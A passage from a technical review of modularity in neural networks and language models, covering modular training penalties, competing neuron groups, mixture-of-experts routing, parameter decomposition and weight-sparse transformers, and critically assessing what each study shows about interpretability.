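where d is the length of the connection. The earlier penalty charges the same for two weights of 1 as for one weight of 2 if the lengths are equal. The logarithm makes the two smaller weights more expensive. With d − 0.95 set to 1 for simplicity, they cost 1.39 together and the single larger weight costs 1.10. Training therefore favours a few strong connections. Soligo and colleagues then removed the weakest connections and trained the networks further without the penalty.

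The networks developed separate modules for movement along different axes, such as left-right and up-down. Each module mainly used the coordinates of objects along its own axis. In the key game, both modules also needed the identity of the target key, so they shared that input.

A standard search for groups with a high modularity score Q tended to cut these modules into pieces that covered only one or two layers. The researchers solved this by merging neighbouring groups whenever this improved the sum of two measures. One is the share of a module's connection weight that stays inside it. The other is how well the groups match those found by searching for neurons with correlated activity.

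To test what a module does, Soligo and colleagues first set all its parameters to −50, which effectively disables it, and let the network play 10,000 games. In the three-dimensional game, disabling the forward-backward module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In one network for the key game, disabling the up-down module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a less strongly penalised network, the reductions were 91% for the up-down module and only 42% for the left-right module.

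These results are not very surprising, because if a module connects mainly to the outputs for up and down, setting its weights to a large negative number will almost certainly suppress those actions. The test confirms which actions the module controls, but it provides little evidence about how the module uses the positions of objects.

Reversing the sign of every parameter in a module was more informative than disabling it. In the key game, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. Disabling the up-down module reduced the ratio to 9 to 1, while reversing its signs led to 103 failures for every success. The reversal made the player act wrongly instead of just moving less, which is good evidence that the module helps choose the correct direction.

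At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the average return, here the share of games won, fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the obstacle games but by only 0.8% in the key game. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters as networks trained without the penalty.

Reading a network also helped fix a fault. Soligo and colleagues trained a network to play Pong and noticed that it had kept strong connections to the opponent's position. The opponent always follows the ball, so its position is a useful clue during training but fails against an opponent that plays differently. They removed this input and retrained the network, with only a minor loss in performance. Pong requires movement along only one axis, and the network had a single module, so the penalty had helped by making the network sparse rather than by dividing it. Other researchers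 had already found the same fault by another method. Soligo and colleagues leave studies with users to future work.

### Penalising weight between clusters

Golechha and colleagues tested a simpler penalty on networks ranging from small classifiers to language models. Training minimises

loss = usual loss − λC,

where C is the share of a layer's squared weight that stays inside clusters. Because C uses squares, a large weight between clusters costs much more than a small one.

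The researchers divided the units of a layer, in order, into four equal blocks, without first looking for natural clusters. Starting from clusters found by a search gave a slightly higher C, but the advantage disappeared during training. Arbitrary blocks make sense in a network trained from scratch, because all hidden units begin with random weights and no grouping is better than another.

In the language model Pythia-70m, two rounds of further training on Wikipedia text with the penalty raised C for four clusters from 0.24 to 0.97. If the clusters are equal in size, the typical weight between them is about 11% as large as the typical weight within them. These small weights between clusters may still carry a lot of information, as Béna and Goodman's experiments with a few cross-connections showed.

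Golechha and colleagues used the sufficiency and necessity tests described earlier to see whether the clusters had different functions. Their "on" intervention leaves only one cluster active, and their "off" intervention removes only that cluster.

#### Small photographs and modular addition

In the CIFAR-10 photograph classifier, the clusters seemed to specialise. Besides the truck cluster mentioned earlier, another could recognise ships on its own and also helped recognise aeroplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues suggest that this is because all three have a pointed front end, but it could also be because photographs of them tend to have large areas of sky or water. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

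The researchers applied the same tests to an ordinary network divided into arbitrary blocks, and these blocks also differed in which classes they affected. Any group of 16 units in a layer of 64 will matter more for some classes than for others. So the truck result alone is not evidence that the penalty gave the clusters separate functions.

The penalty appeared to make circuits smaller. For each class, a program removed the connections that did not contribute and counted the parameters that remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered network.

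Golechha and colleagues argue that this is not simply because the penalty removes connections. They count 1,024 connections between clusters in a network of 271,424 parameters, or 0.37%. The correct number seems to be 3,072, because four equal blocks of a 64×64 matrix contain 1,024 connections and the rest run between blocks. That is still only about 1.1% of the network. However, losing these connections could remove many others indirectly. Each unit that feeds the clustered layer has 4,096 incoming weights. If a class needs only one cluster, the program can discard the 48 units that feed the other three, along with all their incoming weights. The block structure could therefore produce smaller circuits without any deeper reorganisation.

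Circuit size is also only a proxy for interpretability. A smaller circuit has fewer parts to examine, but 62% of a large circuit can still be too much to read. Golechha and colleagues did not compare how long people take to explain the two kinds of circuit or how accurate their explanations are.

In another experiment, a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to add numbers modulo 113. It solved the task completely with a C of 1 in every component, so full separation within the weight matrices did not reduce accuracy. Its internal representation of numbers closely resembled the one other researchers had found in ordinary networks, and Golechha and colleagues conclude from this that it had learned the same algorithm. In an appendix, they describe the modular version as much easier to interpret because there are fewer possible circuits to search, but they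 did not test this in the experiment. Liu and colleagues found three interdependent modules on a similar task, which is a reason for caution about that claim.

#### Language models

The results for language models were mostly negative. Golechha and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia further on Wikipedia text and then checked how often one cluster in a layer was enough to make a correct prediction. For Pythia, the modular and ordinary versions behaved similarly.

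The GPT-2 results don't show whether the model's clusters specialised, partly because the paper interprets the same figure in two opposite ways. According to the main text, usually only one or two clusters of the modular model could make a given prediction alone, whereas three or four often could in the ordinary model. According to an appendix, the figure counts the clusters that *fail* alone, which would mean that three of the modular model's four clusters could often each make the prediction alone. In 80% of cases in a related test, no single cluster of the modular model could make the correct prediction, which is hard to reconcile with either reading.

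Gemma, a model with about a billion parameters, learned to answer chemistry questions from several categories. Its clusters did not specialise in categories, with or without the penalty. The modular version performed worse, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that modularity did not reduce overall performance.

#### A claim that changed

A 2024 workshop version of this work claimed in its title that modular training "aids interpretability". The later paper concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". It still presents the smaller circuits as an advantage, but no longer claims that dividing a layer gives its parts separate, understandable roles.

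Golechha and colleagues suggest that their clusters may be the wrong size, since the natural parts of a task could be finer or coarser than four blocks per layer. Another possible reason is that the loss doesn't reward clusters for doing different jobs. Four clusters that each do a bit of everything have the same C as four specialized clusters if there is equally little exchange between them.

Every cluster in the photograph classifier also receives information from the whole image, because the layer below the clusters is fully connected to the features extracted from the image. Shared inputs reduced specialisation in Béna and Goodman's modules too. The clusters' failure to specialise is evidence against expecting separate functions from a layer divided late in a network. It doesn't test modules that keep different groups of inputs apart from the start, as those trained with the weighted-activity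 regulariser do on suitable tasks.

### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, directly reward groups of neurons for handling different images, without penalizing the weights. They divide a layer into groups and measure how strongly each group responds to an image. The network keeps only the group with the strongest response active and sets the others to zero.

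The training loss has two extra terms, both based on entropy, which measures how evenly a choice is spread over the options. One term favors a clear choice of group for each image, and the other favors even average use of the groups across many images. In the ideal case with four groups, each image is assigned to one group with certainty and each group receives a quarter of the images, so the first entropy is 0 and the second is ln 4, or about 1.39. Without the second term, one group could end up with all the images, because a group that is chosen more often also gets more training. Neither term uses the images' labels, although the ordinary part of the loss does.

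Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with Golechha and colleagues' penalty for comparison. All the networks classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, and the second of their three fully connected hidden layers was divided into four groups. The researchers measured specialisation with mutual information, which here is how much knowing an image's class helps predict which group responds most strongly. Its maximum is again about 1.39.

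| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Penalty on weight between clusters | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Competition lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and made the choice of group far more informative. Related classes, such as different dogs, shared a group about three times as often as they would by chance. The penalty on weights barely changed the mutual information, which agrees with Golechha and colleagues' finding that the penalty does not produce specialists. Rossigneux and Haroun write that this penalty damages accuracy, but in their own experiments it lowered accuracy about as much as competition did.

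#### Specialists that depend on each other

A second experiment shows that groups can specialise without becoming independent. The researchers trained some networks with the same two entropy terms but kept all four groups active. These groups also came to respond to different classes. But accuracy fell sharply when only the strongest group remained active during testing, because the network had learned to combine evidence from all four.

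Training with only one group active per image prevents this, because the chosen group has to do the layer's whole job. Someone reading the network can then ignore the other three groups for that image, since they cannot affect the answer. When all four are active, knowing which group responds most strongly to dogs does not explain how the network recognises a dog.

Damage tests gave weaker evidence of specialisation than mutual information did. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most often, then removed one group at a time. They compared the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on that group's classes with the average drop on all other classes.

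| Training and layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competition, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, the difference is almost the same as for arbitrary groups in an ordinary network, although the mutual information had been many times higher. The effect of competition is much clearer in the third layer. Each result comes from a single trained network, so a small difference between two rows means little.

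In the second layer, the penalty on weights produced even larger differences than competition did, at 21.9 points. But its division of the classes helps a reader little, because one of the four groups owned 69 of the 100 classes in that layer, and one group owned 86 in the third. Competition divided the classes almost evenly, with 23 to 28 in each group.

Adding more groups gave finer divisions but slightly lowered accuracy. With sixteen groups in the second layer, accuracy was 56.8%, and each group's classes came mostly from a single group in a separately trained network with eight groups. The method also worked on two standard image networks, changing accuracy by less than one percentage point in either direction.

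None of these measurements shows whether people understand the network better. A reader who sees which group is active learns roughly what kind of object the network has detected, but not how the group tells one breed of dog from another. Competition divides the images among the groups, but it doesn't divide the pixels as early separation does. Every group still receives features from the whole photograph, so the reader first has to understand the shared layers that produce those features. Dividing the network earlier may be difficult. In a single run, competition in the first fully connected layer lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 57.2%, while competition in the second or third raised it slightly. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that features in the first layer are still too general to belong to one group, and that choosing a group there discards information the other groups could have shared.

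## Modules in language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Almost all language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and update it layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, which copies information between tokens, and a feedforward step, which processes each token separately with a small fully connected network. Both steps take the stream as input and add their results to it.

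### What separation can mean in a transformer

The obvious variable groups in a text are its tokens, or longer passages. Before the first attention step, the stream at each position depends only on the token there. Attention then gives each position a weighted average of values from the positions it can access. Softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so a weight can be tiny but is never exactly zero unless the architecture blocks the connection. Strict early separation therefore ends in the first layer.

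Most models that write text do block some connections, because a token can only receive information from itself and the tokens before it. Suppose a prompt consists of a passage A followed by a passage B. Nothing in B can affect the stream at A's positions, in any layer, so everything the network computes there is a function of A alone. B's positions, however, can take information from A in every layer. The prediction after B is therefore

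output = F(g(A), B),

where g(A) is everything that B's positions can take from A's.

This separation is exact on one side, but the interface is very wide. For each token, every attention step computes a key, which helps determine how much weight other positions give the token, and a value, which is the information those positions copy. The small model described below has four layers and 768 numbers in each key and value, so its interface has 2 × 4 × 768 = 6,144 numbers per token, while identifying one of its 50,277 possible tokens takes less than 16 bits. The formula would hold even if g discarded nothing, as with the modules described earlier that only copied their inputs.

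Separation is also difficult within a single position. The input to a layer is the sum of the token's initial numbers and everything the earlier layers have added, so every layer has a direct connection to every later one. If one part adds a multiple of the vector u to the stream x, and a later part responds to v · x, the first changes the second's input in proportion to u · v. This direct effect is zero only if u and v are perpendicular, and even then normalisation can link the two parts, as noted earlier. A stream of 768 numbers has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions.

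### The superposition objection

A network that represents more features than it has neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled network with few connections.

Suppose two neurons, whose activity can be negative, have to represent three features. The network gives the features directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To detect a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activity with the feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is present, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0. The other two features work the same way. If the second and third are present together, the activity is (−1, 0) and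 the results are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so both appear at half strength.

Ablating the second neuron preserves the first feature, but the second and third features then both produce an activity of (−0.5, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. The three features might belong to three independent computations, but the two neurons can't be divided so that each computation has its own module.

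Features that share neurons interfere only when they occur together, so sharing causes the least interference between features that rarely co-occur. A group of neurons is therefore likely to perform several unrelated functions.

There is some evidence that neurons are better units than this suggests. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that feedforward neurons describe the activity as sparsely as these features do. This makes circuits of neurons more practical, but a neuron in a small circuit for one behaviour may still take part in many other behaviours.

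### Groups of neurons

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for groups of neurons with a common function in two language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. They used 576 sets of yes-or-no questions. Of these, 529 were about which of two senses a word had, 39 were about facts, and 8 were standard tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each set, they measured how well each neuron's highest activity in a text predicted the answer, and counted the best 1% of neurons in each layer as specialists.

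T5 has no built-in groups, so the researchers used correlations between neurons to divide each feedforward layer into 16 groups, without changing the model. Switch Transformer already has 16 experts in every second layer. The table shows the share of groups that contained significantly more specialists than an even spread would produce.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
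| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, groups from correlations | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

Even random groups often pass the test for word senses, because one neuron can be a specialist for many similar questions and the test treats those questions as independent. Comparing the real groups with random ones is therefore more informative than the percentages themselves. The real groups' advantage is clearest for tasks.

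To test whether the groups matter, Zhang and colleagues divided each T5 layer more finely, into 96 groups, and added noise to the groups that best predicted the answers on four tasks. Adding noise to a tenth of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. When the noise affected more than 6% of the neurons, it did more damage in whole groups than in the same number of individually selected specialist neurons. It also damaged performance on five tasks that were not used to select the groups, so the groups are important for tasks in general. But the researchers did not check whether word senses and facts survived, which a double dissociation would require.

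They tested Switch Transformer differently, by restricting which experts it could use in the last four layers and then training it further on each task. It averaged 73.2 points across seven tasks with all its experts, 74.5 with only the specialised ones and 72.8 with only the others. Excluding the specialised experts lowered the average by less than half a point, perhaps because the other experts learned to perform the same functions during the further training.

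The groups' functions settled after about 15% of training, while those of individual neurons settled after about 75%. Random groups also settled later than the real ones, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain the difference.

These groups are somewhat specialised, but the study does not show that they are independent. The method of dividing T5 also works only for models with ReLU units. Golechha and colleagues trained clusters directly in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, but the clusters gave no clear evidence of separate functions.

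### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert is a small feedforward network, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router computes a score for every expert from the stream x, turns the scores into shares gᵢ(x), and keeps the experts with the highest shares. The layer's output is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts,

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. The model gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts in a layer and uses 4 of them for each token. The other 28 contribute exactly zero, so a reader can ignore them for that token and layer.

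The experts within a layer are structurally separate, because no weights connect them. This differs from early separation because the router divides the tokens among the experts without dividing the information about each token. All the experts receive the same stream, which already combines information from the preceding text, and the next layer can use the outputs of all the chosen experts together.

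*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tested whether each expert has one job in gpt-oss-20b and in OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64 experts per token. For each expert, it identified the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose that expert. A language model described each feature in words, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single subject, its 20 features should all be in one cluster. Instead, each expert's features were spread over an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. One expert, for example, responded to both "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and "spices and herbs".

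Features assigned at random would have occupied about 16.6 clusters, so the experts' features are somewhat related. Lasy and colleagues assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may have made the experts look more varied than they are. If several experts handle the same subject, this rule divides that subject's features among them and leaves room in each expert's list for less related ones.

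There are two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated subjects. First, the argument from superposition applies to experts as well as neurons, since subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Second, training usually penalizes uneven use of experts. If most of the text in a training step is about medicine, the router can avoid the penalty only by spreading medical tokens over many experts. Lasy and colleagues note that this pressure is greatest when each step uses little text.

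Some findings seem to support the idea that each expert specialises in one subject. Researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code, found experts that favour particular languages, and switched a model's refusals on and off by ablating a few experts. Lasy and colleagues reply that these results show that an expert takes part in a task but don't establish that it does only that task.

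An expert is therefore a module in its wiring but usually not in its function. Its description has to list several unrelated jobs, and even then it is imprecise. Lasy and colleagues gave another language model descriptions of the experts in gpt-oss-20b and asked it to predict when each expert would be chosen. The predictions scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always answering "yes" gives 0.26. A list of each expert's most common tokens scored 0.30. Models with far more experts have more interpretable routing, according to work that Lasy and colleagues cite, but they need more experts than is efficient.

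The number of possible expert combinations is another obstacle. Each of gpt-oss-20b's 24 layers chooses 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 different sets per layer. Knowing what each expert does would not explain how the chosen experts' outputs work together in later layers.

### Unused freedom in the weights

Saha and colleagues used directions in a layer's activity, rather than neurons, to separate grammar from meaning. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) looked for better directions by asking which features of a network's weights are arbitrary.

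Suppose one unit's activity is always twice another's, a₂ = 2a₁. A unit in the next layer that gives them weights w₁ and w₂ receives

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ = (w₁ + 2w₂)a₁.

The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all give 5a₁. The next unit seems to depend on only one of the two units with the first pair of weights, but on both with the other pairs. An analyst who looked for modules in the weights could reach different conclusions about networks that behave identically on this data.

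Bushnaq and colleagues call this freedom "degeneracy" and describe two other sources of it: redundancy in how the output responds to a layer's activity, and ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same inputs.

To measure the freedom, they consider the volume V(ε) of the set of weight settings that keep the loss below a small number ε. If V(ε) is proportional to ε to the power λ, the network has effectively 2λ parameters. For example, if there are two weights and the loss is w₁², then w₂ can vary freely. The loss stays below ε as long as w₁ is between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is proportional to √ε. This gives λ = 1/2 and one effective parameter.

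Bushnaq and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that modular networks have more freedom of this kind. A small example makes this plausible. Suppose each of two weights can vary without raising the loss as long as the other is zero. If the weights are in modules that do not interact, both can vary at once, and neither counts as an effective parameter. If they interact, the loss might be w₁²w₂². Once one weight moves away from zero, the other must stay at zero to keep the loss from rising, and for very small ε the effective number of parameters is one.

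This would matter because the theory behind the measure predicts that learning favours solutions with more freedom, so training might have some tendency to produce modules even without a regulariser. But the prediction applies directly only at the lowest possible loss, and the experiments described earlier often ended in mixed solutions.

The same work introduces the interaction basis, a set of coordinates for each layer that removes the first two kinds of freedom. In the example above, a single coordinate replaces a₁ and a₂, and its connection to the next unit always has strength 5. Modules would then be groups of coordinates with few connections to other groups. The researchers also prove a link between some kinds of freedom and sparser interactions.

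The same research group tested a version called the local interaction basis in 2024. In a network for modular addition and in a small image classifier, its coordinates interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activity varies along them. Neither test showed that the network had independent parts. In small language models, the local interaction basis brought no substantial improvement. Superposition may be part of the reason, because a set of coordinates cannot contain more directions than the layer has neurons.

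### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition allows more parts than neurons. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of components. Each component responds to one direction in the input and changes the output along one direction. Suppose a layer turns the pair (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y). This layer can be split into one component that adds 1.5(x + y) to both outputs and another that adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When x and y are equal, the second component contributes nothing, so removing it has no effect. Both components use all four weights, so a search for groups of neurons would not find them.

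Two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, had been tested mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Their training procedure has four aims:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one token.
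- Removing the unneeded components, fully or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

The third aim is the closest to independence. Suppose one component adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all unneeded components at once could label both as unneeded. Removing only one changes the output, so the stricter test labels both as needed.

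Without this requirement, a decomposition could fit the data perfectly yet explain nothing. For example, it could be a lookup table, with a separate component for each training text that gives the right output only for that text. The requirement also lets a reader combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for one text and another set for a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both.

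The researchers could not test every combination of removals, so they trained with random removals and with removals that a search program chose to do as much damage as possible. They decomposed 24 weight matrices and ended with about 10,000 active components. Processing a token required 205 of them on average, or 2.1%. Many attention components spanned several attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step), which suggests that heads are not the natural parts either.

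The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.84 when unneeded components were randomly removed, and 2.94 with only the needed components. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The components therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but leave out a good deal of what it learned late in training.

Removals selected to do damage had much larger effects. The table gives the divergence between the predictions of the damaged and original models, where 0 means the predictions are identical.

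| Steps in the search for harmful removals | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For tokens that are likely under the original model, a divergence of 0.83 means that the damaged model's probability is typically about 44% of the original's. At a divergence of 40.2, it is practically zero. These removals affect only components that the method had labelled unneeded, so the components are not strictly independent.

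Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may be too strict a requirement. Unneeded components can have tiny random effects that add up to a large error in exactly the wrong combination, but an analyst is unlikely to select that combination by accident. Although they have no satisfying rule for how much resistance is enough, they think much more is achievable.

Even if the unneeded components were independent, the researchers would still have to explain the needed ones. The 205 components for one token form 20,910 pairs, and the researchers have made only a preliminary study of how components interact at the model's nonlinear units. However, their explanations were precise enough for a simple repair in which they changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single component by hand.

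#### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied parameter decomposition to larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Their method ties each component to a feature in the model's activity and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output. They analysed only one matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The largest model they decomposed throughout was GPT-2 small, with 442,368 components in 72 matrices.

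To test the components, they gave a language model four texts on which one component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to identify the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% for their components and 22% for those found by Bushnaq and colleagues' older method. This suggests that the older method does not yet scale, although the comparison was made by the developers of a rival method and used a deeper model than the older method was designed with.

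Cao and colleagues also removed components to change one chosen feature. In Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. But by their measure, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% of the change in the other features, so the removals still had wide side effects.

Their method also leaves out the requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination, because including it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. The resulting components are sparse and easier to label, but the study does not show that they are independent. The researchers describe a related method, from *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), as a search for sparse representations of the weights that help extract circuits. That aim does not require independent parts either.

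### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to have few connections, rather than decomposing a finished model. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Having few connections should reduce superposition, because spreading a feature over many neurons requires more of them.

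The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers then made 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as possible while keeping the loss below a target, replacing each removed unit's activity with its average. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. The circuits were sufficient for their tasks, and also necessary, because removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

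The quotation-mark circuit needs only 9 connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the matching closing mark.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens gives 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same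 mistake. The confirmed prediction is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's small size is.

The circuits are small but not isolated from the rest of the network. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections. The connections that the circuits don't use may carry signals for other tasks, or signals that matter on texts unlike the test examples. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the approach's advantage as certainty that interactions are sparse, which is weaker than certainty that groups of units do not interact.

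A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Making a model sparser at the same total size makes it less capable, although making it larger improves this trade-off. Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

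So they also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with simple maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

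#### Do the circuits describe the whole model?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's real computation. Any method that selects a subnetwork by how well it performs carries this risk, including Csordás and colleagues' masks. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units at their averages is not a perfect test.

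In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights on ordinary text instead of selecting tasks. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and, in a separate test, only where it did not.

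Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring the weight only where its rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, which recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.0008, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 100% − 20%, which is 80%. A weight counted as interpretable if its score was reliably at least 75% on new text and its rule applied to no more than half of the tokens.

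| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The sparse models did far better, especially for weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter of which had a reliable rule. But even in the best model, most of the nonzero weights had no short rule that worked. The test also covers only one weight at a time, so it does not show whether a weight's effect depends on the others. One would need to know that to treat a group of weights as a module.
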